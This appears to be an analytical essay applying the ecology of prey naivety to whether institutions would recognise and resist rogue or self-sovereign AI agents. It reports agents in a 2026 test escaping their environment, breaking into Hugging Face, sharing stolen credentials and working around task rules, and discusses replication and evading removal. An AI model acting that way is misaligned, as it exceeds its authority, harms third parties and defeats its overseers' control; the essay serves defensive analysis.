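# Whether human institutions would be naive toward novel AI agents

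## What prey naivety is and how it applies to institutions

Prey naivety is the failure of an animal to recognise a predator, or to defend itself properly against one, because neither it nor its ancestors have enough experience of that kind of predator. Ecologists use the idea to explain why predators introduced by people often do so much damage. A standard example is the kākāpō, a flightless parrot of New Zealand. Its ancestors lived without mammalian predators, so it nests on the ground and makes mating calls that predators can track. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, put the surviving population at 126 birds. Alien predators have about twice the impact of native predators on native prey, according to Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017) in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, and ecologists commonly attribute the difference to naivety.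 Paolucci (2013) offered the same explanation for the effects of alien herbivores on plants.

The same question applies to human institutions. Security teams, courts, regulators and markets built their defences against people, and they now also have to deal with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an account. Most AI agents do roughly what their operators want. A rogue agent acts outside what its operator authorised, for any reason, such as being hijacked by a criminal or misreading its instructions. A self-sovereign agent runs on computing power it pays for itself, and no person or company controls it.

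Some people expect institutions to be as naive toward such agents as the kākāpō was toward cats. Others answer that humans, unlike parrots, can prepare for an enemy they have only imagined. A third view is that the question is misconceived, because an AI agent is just another piece of software or another tool for criminals, and institutions have plenty of experience with both.

### The levels of naivety

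Ecologists at first classed prey as either naive or not. In 2007 Peter Banks and Christopher Dickman proposed levels of naivety instead, and most later work has adopted them.

At level 1 the prey does not recognise the predator as a threat, so it does nothing. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) cites a classic example from Charles Darwin, who wrote of "very silly" birds, on an island where no people had lived, that let hunters walk right up to them. At level 2 the prey recognises the threat but makes the wrong kind of response. *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New Zealand mudsnails, which hide under rocks when they detect crayfish. Hiding there works against fish, but crayfish are often under the rocks too. At level 3 the prey makes the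 right kind of response but it is too weak to work, as when the animal runs from a new predator that is faster.

Some accounts add a level 4 for prey that over-respond, such as an animal that hides for so long that it goes hungry. Sources disagree about its origin. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024) credits all four levels to Banks and Dickman, while Carthey and Blumstein credit Banks and Dickman with three and trace the fourth to a 2014 review. Carthey and Blumstein appear to be right. That review, *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions* (Carthey and Banks, 2014), discusses three levels and then considers "a potential extension", and *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) still lists only three. Over-response is also a different kind of failure,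 since the animal escapes the predator but loses food.

The border between levels 2 and 3 is blurry. European water voles flee into their burrows from the American mink, an introduced predator, and female mink are small enough to follow them in. Sih and colleagues call this an inappropriate response, but it could equally be described as a sound defence that fails against small mink.

### How experience with one enemy carries over to another

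On the usual account, an animal's ability to recognise an enemy it has never met depends on its eco-evolutionary experience, which is the past exposure of the individual or its lineage to similar enemies. Saul and Jeschke (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary experience in novel species interactions*, treat this experience as a matter of degree and use it to sort newly arriving species into four categories of risk. An individual can lack experience that its lineage has. Moseby (2015) distinguishes animals that are naive because they have lived away from predators, as is common among captive-bred animals, from those that are naive because their lineage never evolved alongside the predator in question.

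Carthey and Blumstein turned the idea into a series of questions about a newly arrived predator. The first is whether the prey's lineage has lived with predators of any kind. If it has not, they predict naivety. If it has, the next question is whether any of those predators belonged to the same archetype as the newcomer. An archetype is the set of predators against which a given suite of defences works, and in practice biologists use the taxonomic family as a stand-in. If the archetype matches, the prey should recognise the newcomer and defend itself well, perhaps excessively. If it does not match, the prey may still notice a general sign of a predator, such as forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous smell that comes from digesting meat. Some animals also fear anything new. But prey that rely on a general sign may know only that there is danger, and may use a defence that evolved against a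 quite different animal. If the newcomer carries no such sign, the prediction is level 1 naivety.

Sih and colleagues describe a trade-off in the cues that prey use to detect predators. Prey that respond only to a specific cue, such as the smell of one predator, avoid false alarms but will miss a newcomer with a different smell. Prey that respond to general cues, such as the chemicals that any injured animal releases into the water, will detect the newcomer but also flee from many harmless things. An animal that can escape at the last second can wait for a specific cue, while a slower one is safer responding to general cues. The worst case in their scheme is an invader that resembles a familiar predator closely enough to trigger the usual defence but differs enough to defeat it, so that the prey spends effort on the defence and still dies.

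Bandicoots, which are small Australian marsupials, offer a test of whether experience with one predator carries over to a similar one. Dogs and cats both arrived with European settlers about 200 years ago. Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, surveyed Sydney residents and found that bandicoots avoided yards with dogs but not yards with cats. They attributed this to the dingo, a close relative of the dog that reached the Australian mainland about 4,000 years ago. Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so Frank and colleagues ran a similar survey of 548 residents in Hobart. Residents there reported bandicoots about as often in yards with dogs as in yards without them (the odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.62). Dogs were still a threat, since 14 residents reported that dogs had killed bandicoots. The comparison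 is rough because the respondents were volunteers and the two cities have a different mix of bandicoot species. Still, the result is what we would expect if mainland bandicoots had learned about dogs from dingoes.

Experience with one predator does not always help prey recognise a new one, even when the two are very similar. Frank and colleagues cite Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of the Pacific rat, which has lived alongside them for thousands of years, but ignore the smell of the ship rat, a member of the same genus that arrived less than 300 years ago. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites a study with the opposite result, in which skinks with a long history of Pacific rats did avoid ship rats.

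### How often wild prey turn out to be naive

Lasting naivety is harder to find than textbooks suggest, at least among land mammals. Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, analysed 94 responses to predator cues in Australia, the country with the worst record of mammal extinctions. Native mammals consistently recognised foxes as a threat, possibly again because of their experience with dingoes. They also responded to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they responded by taking risks rather than being cautious. That looks more like level 2 naivety than level 1.

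Wallach and colleagues pooled 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal from around the world, all of which measured wariness at the scent of a predator. The animals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. It made no difference how long ago the introduced predator had arrived or how closely it resembled the local predators. The lack of an effect from resemblance is a problem for the theory of archetypes. The predator's size relative to the prey did predict wariness.

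Wooster and colleagues then directly tested how prey respond to foxes on three continents. They buried peanut fragments in trays of sand in the deserts of Australia, where foxes are introduced, and of Israel and California, where foxes are native. They put either fox droppings or the dung of a local herbivore next to each tray and filmed the small mammals that came to feed. In all three regions, the animals were more vigilant when they smelled fox. The Australian animals also spent less time at the trays but ate just as much, so Wooster and colleagues could not conclude that they were over-responding. When they combined their results with earlier work, for a total of 80 experiments, they again found no significant difference between prey responses to native and introduced foxes.

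These are good studies, but none of them can test species that have died out, a weakness Wooster and colleagues acknowledge. Foxes had lived beside the Australian animals in the experiment for more than a century, and any species that failed to recognise a fox in the early years may no longer exist. Three species of potoroo, another small marsupial, went extinct about ten years after foxes settled in parts of New South Wales. Smelling a dropping is also a much easier test than meeting a live fox. Wallach and colleagues deliberately left out animals with no experience of the predator, and they accept that naivety at first contact is well supported. Institutions are at or near first contact with rogue agents, so the evidence about inexperienced prey is the most relevant to them, and it mostly favours naivety.

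Inexperienced prey do not always under-react. In *Fear of the new*, Raven, MacNeil and colleagues (2026) tested kōura, a New Zealand crayfish that has long coexisted with native eels but has no such history with catfish, which people introduced in 1877. Each crayfish sat in a tank with a shelter on its side of a mesh barrier. On the other side, the researchers put a catfish, an eel or nothing. In the dark, when kōura are normally active, those next to a catfish hid significantly more than those next to an eel. Raven and colleagues interpret this as a general fear of the unfamiliar, but the evidence is thin. The dark trials included only 11 crayfish with each fish, and neither group differed significantly from the crayfish with no fish next to them. The effect disappeared in the light. The crayfish also came from lakes where eels are rare or absent, so eels may have been unfamiliar to these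 individuals, even though their lineage had long lived with them. And since catfish do eat kōura, the extra hiding may have been warranted.

### The invader may be naive too

An introduced predator is also unfamiliar with the local prey and dangers, and Sih and colleagues argue that this can leave it with a "novelty disadvantage". Many introduced predators fail to establish themselves, and ecologists hear most about the minority that succeed. In *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours. Predators ate all of the recently introduced Asian shore crabs, but only one crab from each of two longer-established species. The Asian crab suffered from its own naivety, but it also benefited from that of native clams, which failed to recognise it as a predator. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide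 landscape‐scale biological control* notes that introduced prey may similarly lack defences against local predators, but that nobody has yet shown how general this weakness is among vertebrates.

Sih and colleagues also suggest that an invader should have an advantage from the start when its home community works much like the one it enters, but the new community contains nothing like the invader. AI agents fit this description uncomfortably well. The models behind them learn from a vast amount of human writing, including manuals, security advice and accounts of past crimes, so an agent may arrive knowing a fair amount about how a bank or a court works, while the bank knows little about agents. The fit is imperfect because agents also lack some knowledge. Reading about a bank's defences is different from having got past them, and an agent may fall into a trap that an experienced burglar would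 avoid.

### Naivety is a comparison

Naivety is a worse defence against an unfamiliar threat than against a familiar one of similar strength, caused by lack of experience. An institution is therefore not naive merely because an AI agent defeats it. Ecologists make the same distinction: Wallach and colleagues counted only a weaker response to introduced predators than to native ones as evidence of naivety. They also point out that captive-bred animals, once released, are often killed by both introduced and native predators, which shows that they are easy prey but not that they are especially vulnerable to unfamiliar predators.

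Suppose a company takes forty days to notice a human intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and just as long to notice an AI agent that does the same. The company has poor security but shows no sign of naivety toward AI agents. If it catches the human in five days and the agent in forty, naivety becomes a plausible explanation.

Naivety is not the only possible explanation when an AI agent gets past an institution's defenses, because the agent may simply be the stronger opponent. Ecologists face the same difficulty, since an invader can do great harm either because the prey are unprepared or because it is an unusually good hunter. Wallach and colleagues could use body size to measure how dangerous each predator was, but no comparable measure exists for intruders. The closest substitute would be a trial in which skilled people and AI agents attack the same target with the same access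 and the same amount of time. Without such a trial, anyone who claims that an institution was naive has to show that a competent human could have done everything the agent did.

The words "because of lack of experience" add a condition. If inexperience is the cause, the weakness should shrink as experience grows. A court that handles its fiftieth case about an AI agent as badly as its first probably lacks the powers or the money to do better.

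### Four tests for an institution

With the comparison in place, the levels become questions that one can put to a real case, such as the AI break-ins of 2026.

| Question | An example of failure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone detect the actor? | The agent leaves traces in a log that nobody reads. | 1 |
| Did they classify it correctly? | Staff see the activity and take it for a customer or a software fault. | 1 |
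| Did the response suit it? | Police look for a suspect to arrest while the agent goes on running. | 2 |
| Did the response work? | A company closes the agent's accounts, but more slowly than the agent opens new ones. | 3 |

Level 1 needs two questions because an institution can notice something without understanding what it is. A security team that mistakes a rogue agent for a human intruder is a borderline case. The team has recognised a threat, so it has passed level 1. If the mistake leads it to choose a defence that works only on people, the failure belongs at level 2. If the team would have responded the same way to either intruder, for example by cancelling the stolen password, the mistake may do no harm.

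Over-response is also a risk, although the table doesn't cover it. A bank that blocks every automated visitor, like prey that flee from every large moving object, will keep out rogue agents but also the many agents that its own customers have sent.

Recognition lag is a numerical measure for the level 1 questions. It is the time from the first observable sign of an agent's activity to the point when the institution concerned classifies the agent correctly. The lag starts when the sign becomes observable, even if nobody looks at it until much later. Different institutions can have different lags for the same agent. A security team might classify it correctly within a day, and a regulator only after a month. The average recorded lag will tend to be too short, because agents that nobody ever recognises have no recorded lag. This is similar to the problem of the extinct potoroos, except that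 the missing cases here are the predators rather than the prey.

### Where the comparison strains

Institutions can adapt faster than animals that rely on inherited instincts. A bandicoot's fear of dogs may have taken thousands of years to evolve, but a bank can change its rules in an afternoon, hire people with relevant experience, or learn from a robbery at another bank. Within limits, it can also prepare for things that have not happened yet. If slow evolution were the only cause of naivety, institutions would be at little risk of it.

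But animals can also learn quickly, so the gap in speed between them and institutions is narrower than it looks. Wallach and colleagues describe burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial, that became warier within 18 months of living with cats. Carthey and Blumstein mention fish that learn the smell of a predator from a single experience. Animals can lose wariness just as fast. Northern quolls that spent 13 years on an island without dingoes or cats became less responsive to the scent of both. Organisations similarly lose knowledge when experienced staff leave, or when a threat is absent for so long that nobody will pay to guard against it.

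Selection also works differently on institutions. Prey that fail to avoid a predator die, and the survivors' descendants are warier. A ministry or court that fails usually carries on with the same powers and often the same people. It can learn from the failure, but nothing forces it to. An institution also has many parts, so one department may see the intruder while another has the authority to act. From outside, a failure to pass on a message can then look the same as a failure to recognise a threat.

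AI agents also differ from predators such as the foxes that hunt bandicoots. Most AI agents do lawful work for someone, and the same model may do a firm's accounts and later break into a server. Being an AI agent is therefore a poor sign of danger, and an institution has to recognise the subtler signs that an agent is exceeding its authority. But people build AI agents, and their makers can inspect and alter them, which no one could do with foxes.

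Finally, AI agents can change much faster than a predator such as the fox. Carthey and Banks argued in their Sydney study that an alien predator cannot remain new for ever, because the prey must either die out or learn. Their argument depends on the predator changing slowly. Developers replace the models inside AI agents every few months, and a defence that a security team has learned against one model may not work against the next. Institutions could therefore learn much faster than bandicoots and still be naive toward the newest agents.

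## The case that institutions would be naive

The argument that institutions would be naive toward rogue agents begins with where their defences came from. Stated carefully, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions build most of their defences in response to harm they have already suffered.
2. People caused nearly all of that harm, where it was deliberate.
3. Many of the defences therefore depend on human traits. Institutions look for the signs that people leave, and they use obstacles and penalties that work on people.
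4. AI agents lack some of those traits.
5. So when institutions first meet rogue agents, some defences will fail that would have stopped an equally capable person.

The conclusion fits the definition of naivety because it compares an agent with an equally capable person. It is also fairly modest, since it covers only some defences and only the first encounters. How much it matters depends on how many defences rely on human traits and how far AI agents lack those traits.

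### Traits that defences take for granted

A human-adversary defence is a safeguard that works only if the opponent has human traits, such as fear of punishment. The table lists seven of these traits.

| Human trait | A defence that relies on it | How an AI agent differs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Leaving minor weaknesses unfixed, on the bet that no intruder will find and combine them | Many agents can search at once and combine what they find |
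| Fatigue | Delays and tedious obstacles that make an intruder give up | It can keep trying for as long as it has computing power |
| A single location | Arrest, and laws that apply within one country | It can run on servers in several countries |
| Fear of punishment | Fines and prison | It has no body to imprison and may be indifferent to a fine |
| A stable identity | Blacklists, credit histories and criminal records | It can open new accounts or use other people's |
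| High cost of copying | Crippling a gang by removing its one skilled member | It can start copies of itself that have the same skills |
| Difficulty of coordinating | Counting on slow communication and quarrels to hold a group back | Agents can pool their findings in a shared file |

The best evidence for these differences comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI told other organisations to stop assuming that skilled attackers need continuous human direction, work through an attack in a straight line, or are limited by how much individual people can attend to and coordinate.

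The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. A person would probably have tired and given up on these, but the agents kept going and looked for ways around the rules. As a result, these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on a message board the agents had improvised. The agents also used the board to coordinate. One found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others.

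OpenAI has some reason to stress how novel the attackers were, since the failure was its own. But it also concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that the basics matter as much as ever, such as giving each user as little access as possible, separating networks and checking logins strictly. These measures don't depend on the intruder being human, so the table describes only part of what protects a company. The comparison with *individual* attackers also slightly overstates how novel the agents are, because a large criminal gang can work in shifts, share what it finds and replace a member who gets arrested.

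For location and copying, the argument relies more on theory. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out two conditions an agent would have to meet to survive without an owner. Its expected income has to cover its running costs, and it has to start new copies faster than others remove them. The second condition matters because a hosting company can stop even a well-funded agent if it runs on only one server. If hosting companies remove ten copies a day and the agent starts twelve, the companies are failing to contain it, which is level 3 naivety if inexperience makes them slow. Qu and colleagues add that regulation tied to a place or a legal entity may work less well on such an agent, and that courts may need a stable target that can hold assets.

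No agent has yet been shown to live this way for long, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to copy themselves elsewhere. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues named earning a living as a major obstacle, citing a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. That obstacle has shrunk quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that its newest public model scored 41.3% on the same test.

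### AI agents as a new species

Dean Ball, who works on AI policy, makes the ecological comparison in "On the loose", an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He points out that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were rogue but not self-sovereign. Their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have shut them down. Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are coming soon and that nothing could have prevented this. They might escape during testing or from a commercial service, or somebody might release them on purpose. Ball says he has met people who intend to do so, some of them well funded.

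The best analogy Ball can find for swarms of self-sovereign agents is "the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem", with the entire digital world as the ecosystem. The need to pay for computing power limits their numbers. Some would do online gig work, but Ball expects competition among agents to push the pay down to subsistence level. Crime often pays better, so he expects many to steal, or to search large datasets for people's secrets and exploit what they find.

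Ecosystems also contain species that benefit one another, and Ball thinks institutions will determine whether agents do better by preying on others or by cooperating. He therefore opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, which would shut the lawful ones out of legitimate work and push them toward crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would rather give agents persistent identifiers, so that others can trace what they do and exclude the criminal ones. No such system exists, few people are working on one, and Ball doubts that the United States can build it.

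Other researchers see similar gaps in markets. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that a vast economy of AI agents is on course to emerge without anyone designing it, and that it will trade too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee directly. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

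Inexperience explains quite well why there is no register of ownerless software, though an institution that does not exist cannot strictly be called naive. Nobody had a reason to build such a register before ownerless software was possible.

The weakest part of Ball's essay is its certainty. To show that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, he offers little more than the trend in capabilities and the fact that some people want to release them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes a related claim, that an agent becomes independent once it has a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking anyone, but whoever runs the servers can still switch it off. Ball's analogy to introduced species also supports his prediction less than it seems to, because many introduced species die out. He partly allows for this, accepting that operating independently may prove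 unprofitable and that such agents may be few.

Ball ends with an apology. He says that he and, he thinks, many of his colleagues expected something like this for years but spoke candidly about it only in private. In public they used tamer, more abstract terms, because speaking plainly meant being called a "doomer" and losing influence, and because some people in AI safety found the prospect too distressing to face. This is one person's account of his profession, but if he is right, people may foresee a threat and the institutions that need to prepare may still never hear about it. The subject has since become more respectable. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, published Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents* after four AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped during tests.

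### Organisations that missed warnings

Historians and sociologists have studied why institutions have often failed to act on good evidence of a coming disaster. Their work is mainly relevant to the first premise, that institutions prepare for what has already happened to them.

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) showed that the United States was well informed before the Japanese attack of 1941. It could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's moves correctly. But several agencies each held part of the evidence, and the signs pointing to Hawaii were lost among others pointing to Siberia or a southward advance. This was a narrow level 1 failure, because officials knew that Japan was dangerous but did not recognise this particular attack.

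The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a reason in his foreword to the book (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Planners, he wrote, tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has considered looks strange, so they judge it unlikely and never consider it. If Schelling is right, inexperience can sustain itself even in an organisation with excellent intelligence.

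In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner used public inquiries to compare three major disasters. He found that each had an incubation period, in which warning signs built up without anyone noticing or understanding them. People held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, dismissed complaints from outsiders and played down the danger as it emerged. They also concentrated on "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the larger one. This too is level 1. The review *Barry Turner* quotes his remark that organisations coordinate by getting their decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of consideration. If so, every organisation has some blind spots that hiring more observant people would not remove.

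In both of these studies, people overlooked or misread the evidence. Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* describes something different at NASA. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen hot gas erode the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Before the loss of Columbia 17 years later, they had repeatedly seen pieces of foam strike the shuttle. Both problems were well known at the agency. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed that they had fixed the problem. Recurring damage came to look normal, and each safe return seemed to confirm that it was. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. It is level 1 naivety in the sense that NASA saw the sign and classified it as harmless, but inexperience was hardly the cause, since NASA grew more confident with experience. An institution could learn the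 same wrong lesson from AI agents if it repeatedly sees them break small rules without serious harm.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the closest match to naivety in the ecological sense. *9/11 Report Assails Failures*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Thomas Kean, the chairman of the 9/11 Commission, calling them "above all, a failure of imagination". But *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the Commission's report, shows that some officials did imagine such an attack. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among Osama bin Laden's options. They judged it unlikely because it would leave no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

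The analysts had recognised a threat but assumed that these hijackers would want what earlier hijackers had wanted. That is close to level 2, and on the day itself the defences clearly failed at level 2. The Commission, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*, judged the existing procedures for hijackings "unsuited in every respect" to what followed. More widely, the government could put individuals on trial, and it could threaten, sanction or fight hostile states. Neither approach suited al-Qaeda, a loose network with no territory or citizens to threaten. A self-sovereign agent would be even harder to treat as an individual or a state.

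These studies support the argument less than they first seem to. Japan's navy was a familiar kind of enemy, and NASA knew its shuttle better than anyone. If institutions also miss warnings about familiar dangers, their failures may show general weakness rather than naivety. Schelling's reasoning suggests that novelty makes matters worse, and the FAA's mistake is a good example, but none of the studies measured how much worse.

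### Objections and replies

One objection is that defenders can recognise a threat they haven't met before. A prison guard who has never seen a drone will still be suspicious of a machine that hovers over the wall at night with a parcel. Security teams can generalise in the same way, because a sudden request for administrator rights is suspicious whoever makes it. Many animals also seem to generalise this way, judging by the experiments that Wallach and colleagues pooled.

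The best reply is that generalising can lead a defender to the wrong defence. The FAA's analysts made this mistake when they generalised from hijackers who wanted to negotiate. Australian mammals likewise notice cats but often respond by taking risks. This reply is convincing for level 2. For level 1, anyone who makes it concedes most of the point and needs a further reason to expect institutions to overlook rogue agents altogether, such as how closely a rogue agent's activity resembles a lawful agent's.

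The organisational research also has a selection problem, which makes missed warnings look more common than they are. Wohlstetter, Turner and Vaughan all started from disasters, and warnings that work don't lead to public inquiries. The review of Turner's work quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who noted that accident investigators examine systems that failed but not similar ones that didn't.

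Vaughan reports that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. It handled those ambiguous warnings badly, and the first signs of a rogue agent are likely to be ambiguous too. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), Wohlstetter compared Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war. She found that American officials had underestimated the risks their opponent would take in both cases. That suggests the misjudgement is common, but also that a government can recover from it in time. The studies are better evidence of how warnings get lost than of how often this happens.

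Hindsight creates a further difficulty, because a sign that seems obvious now was once buried among many others. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the Commission that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists numbered at least in the tens of thousands. The Commission took this seriously, but its main criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would give each attack away, collect intelligence on those signs and prepare defences against the worst possibilities. The Commission found that nobody had regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and concluded that it was "not really tried". This supports the claim that institutions neglect unfamiliar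 threats but weakens the claim that they are bound to, since every step can be carried out before the first attack.

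## The case that foresight makes people unlike naive prey

An animal learns about a new predator by meeting it, or by being near another animal that does. People have more ways to prepare. They can describe an enemy that nobody has met yet, as novelists and military planners often do, and rehearse against it. They can learn from another organisation's loss, because the victim can write down what happened. People also build AI agents themselves, so they can test the agents and change their behaviour before anyone else encounters them.

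If institutions use these abilities, they may not be naive toward rogue agents at all. Their defences against agents only have to be about as good as their defences against equally capable people. They can meet that standard without predicting every detail or stopping every attack.

The break-in of July 2026 shows how fast people can spread a lesson in writing, whereas a bandicoot in Hobart learns nothing from a death in Sydney. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week that it detected the intrusion. Its staff had found that commercial AI models refused to help them analyse the attack, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They advised other organisations to choose and check such a model before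 they need it. Any security team could act on that advice the same day.

There is also good evidence that AI developers can restrain their agents. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) presented the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. When the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's normal safety filters on, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it failed in the rest. But the researchers did not try to get around the filters. Filters on a company's servers also don't restrain models that criminals can download and run themselves.

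### How good the forecasts were

Researchers described rogue agents years before 2026 and broke the idea down into skills they could measure. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to earn money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and change approach when a plan fails. Their four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks. One agent, told to steal a consenting Harvard student's password, researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that their tests could not rule this out for the next generation.

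The UK government's AI Security Institute later built a more detailed test, *RepliBench*, which covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, copying them to new machines, getting money or computing power, and staying out of human control. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. No model fooled an identity check with a fake photograph and ID card, though the institute expected better image generators to change that. The institute wanted safeguards and early warning systems in place before the abilities fully emerged.

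METR made the closest forecast a few months before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to remove. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July agents did not set themselves up to survive a shutdown, so METR was right about both the danger and its limits. OpenAI, the company involved, had taken part in the assessment and so had been warned.

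*ExploitGym*, published in May, contained a more specific clue. To prove that it has broken in, an agent must retrieve a secret code called a flag. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but for 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was assigned. Usually it had come across an easier flaw nearby. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for a new way in.

Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, but Laurie Voss (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that the company had therefore helped to predict "exactly this behavior". The agents in the paper attacked flaws they had not been assigned, but those flaws were in the test's own target machines. The paper did record the habit behind the July break-in: an agent that cannot succeed in the intended way looks for another. OpenAI had taken precautions. By Voss's account,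 the agents in the break-in could reach the network only through one internal server that supplied software packages, but they found an unknown flaw in it.

Hugging Face's staff wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario their industry had been forecasting. They already had a category for what they were seeing, which prey at level 1 lack. The forecasts therefore count against the strongest version of the naivety argument, which is that rogue agents would take everyone by surprise.

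### Deliberate preparation

Some institutions have also begun to act on the forecasts. Several AI companies have promised, in published safety frameworks, to test whether a model could undermine human control. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would commit sabotage, and METR, an outside group, checked the work in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a workshop on AI scenarios that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted for about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives. Chinese emergency plans put AI security incidents in the same class as natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a Chinese standards committee has issued a guide to handling emergencies caused by generative AI.

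Emergency planners have experience with threats whose form and timing they don't know. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to assess how well the US government could detect and respond to a loss of control over AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a "playbook" for the same problem. They distinguish between minor incidents that are easy to contain, incidents that do great damage but can still be stopped, and human extinction. They argue that without these distinctions, officials may raise alarms over small incidents and make people sceptical of the larger danger.

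Their practical advice is to limit where an organisation uses an AI system, which tools the system has and what it may do with them. A bank could follow this advice today without predicting what a rogue agent will want. The limits would help against a hijacked agent, a misaligned one or one with an ordinary software fault.

### From forecast to defence

A correct forecast protects nobody by itself. At least five things have to happen before it becomes a working defence:

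1. Someone predicts the threat.
2. Decision-makers believe the prediction.
3. They make someone responsible for acting on it.
4. They give that person or office enough money and staff.
5. Someone tests the defence and fixes what fails.

If each link held four times out of five, independently of the others, only about one threat in three would meet a tested defence. The links aren't independent, because an official who believes a forecast is more likely to pay for a defence. But the calculation shows how an institution can be fairly good at every step and still usually be unprepared.

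The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call the result a "predictable surprise", meaning an event that surprises people who already had all the information they needed to foresee it. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises their remedy as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Recognition roughly covers the first two links, and prioritisation and mobilisation cover most of the rest.

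People can foresee a threat in outline and still miss details. Hugging Face's staff knew that autonomous attackers were coming but did not foresee that commercial models would refuse to help investigate one. Running an old attack log through those models would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Rehearsals are good at finding such problems, which general forecasts tend to miss.

People disbelieve warnings for several reasons, some of them sensible. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (*Missed opportunities*, 2014) that busy people who see something they can't interpret often choose not to learn more, partly because they don't expect bad news to make them happier. People also have a reason to discount a warning they can't check when they know its author has something to sell. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, expects many readers to dismiss talk of self-sovereign agents as hype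 from AI companies that want to suppress open-weight competitors and raise their own valuations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners, and that one of the main findings was that the government cannot verify what AI companies claim.

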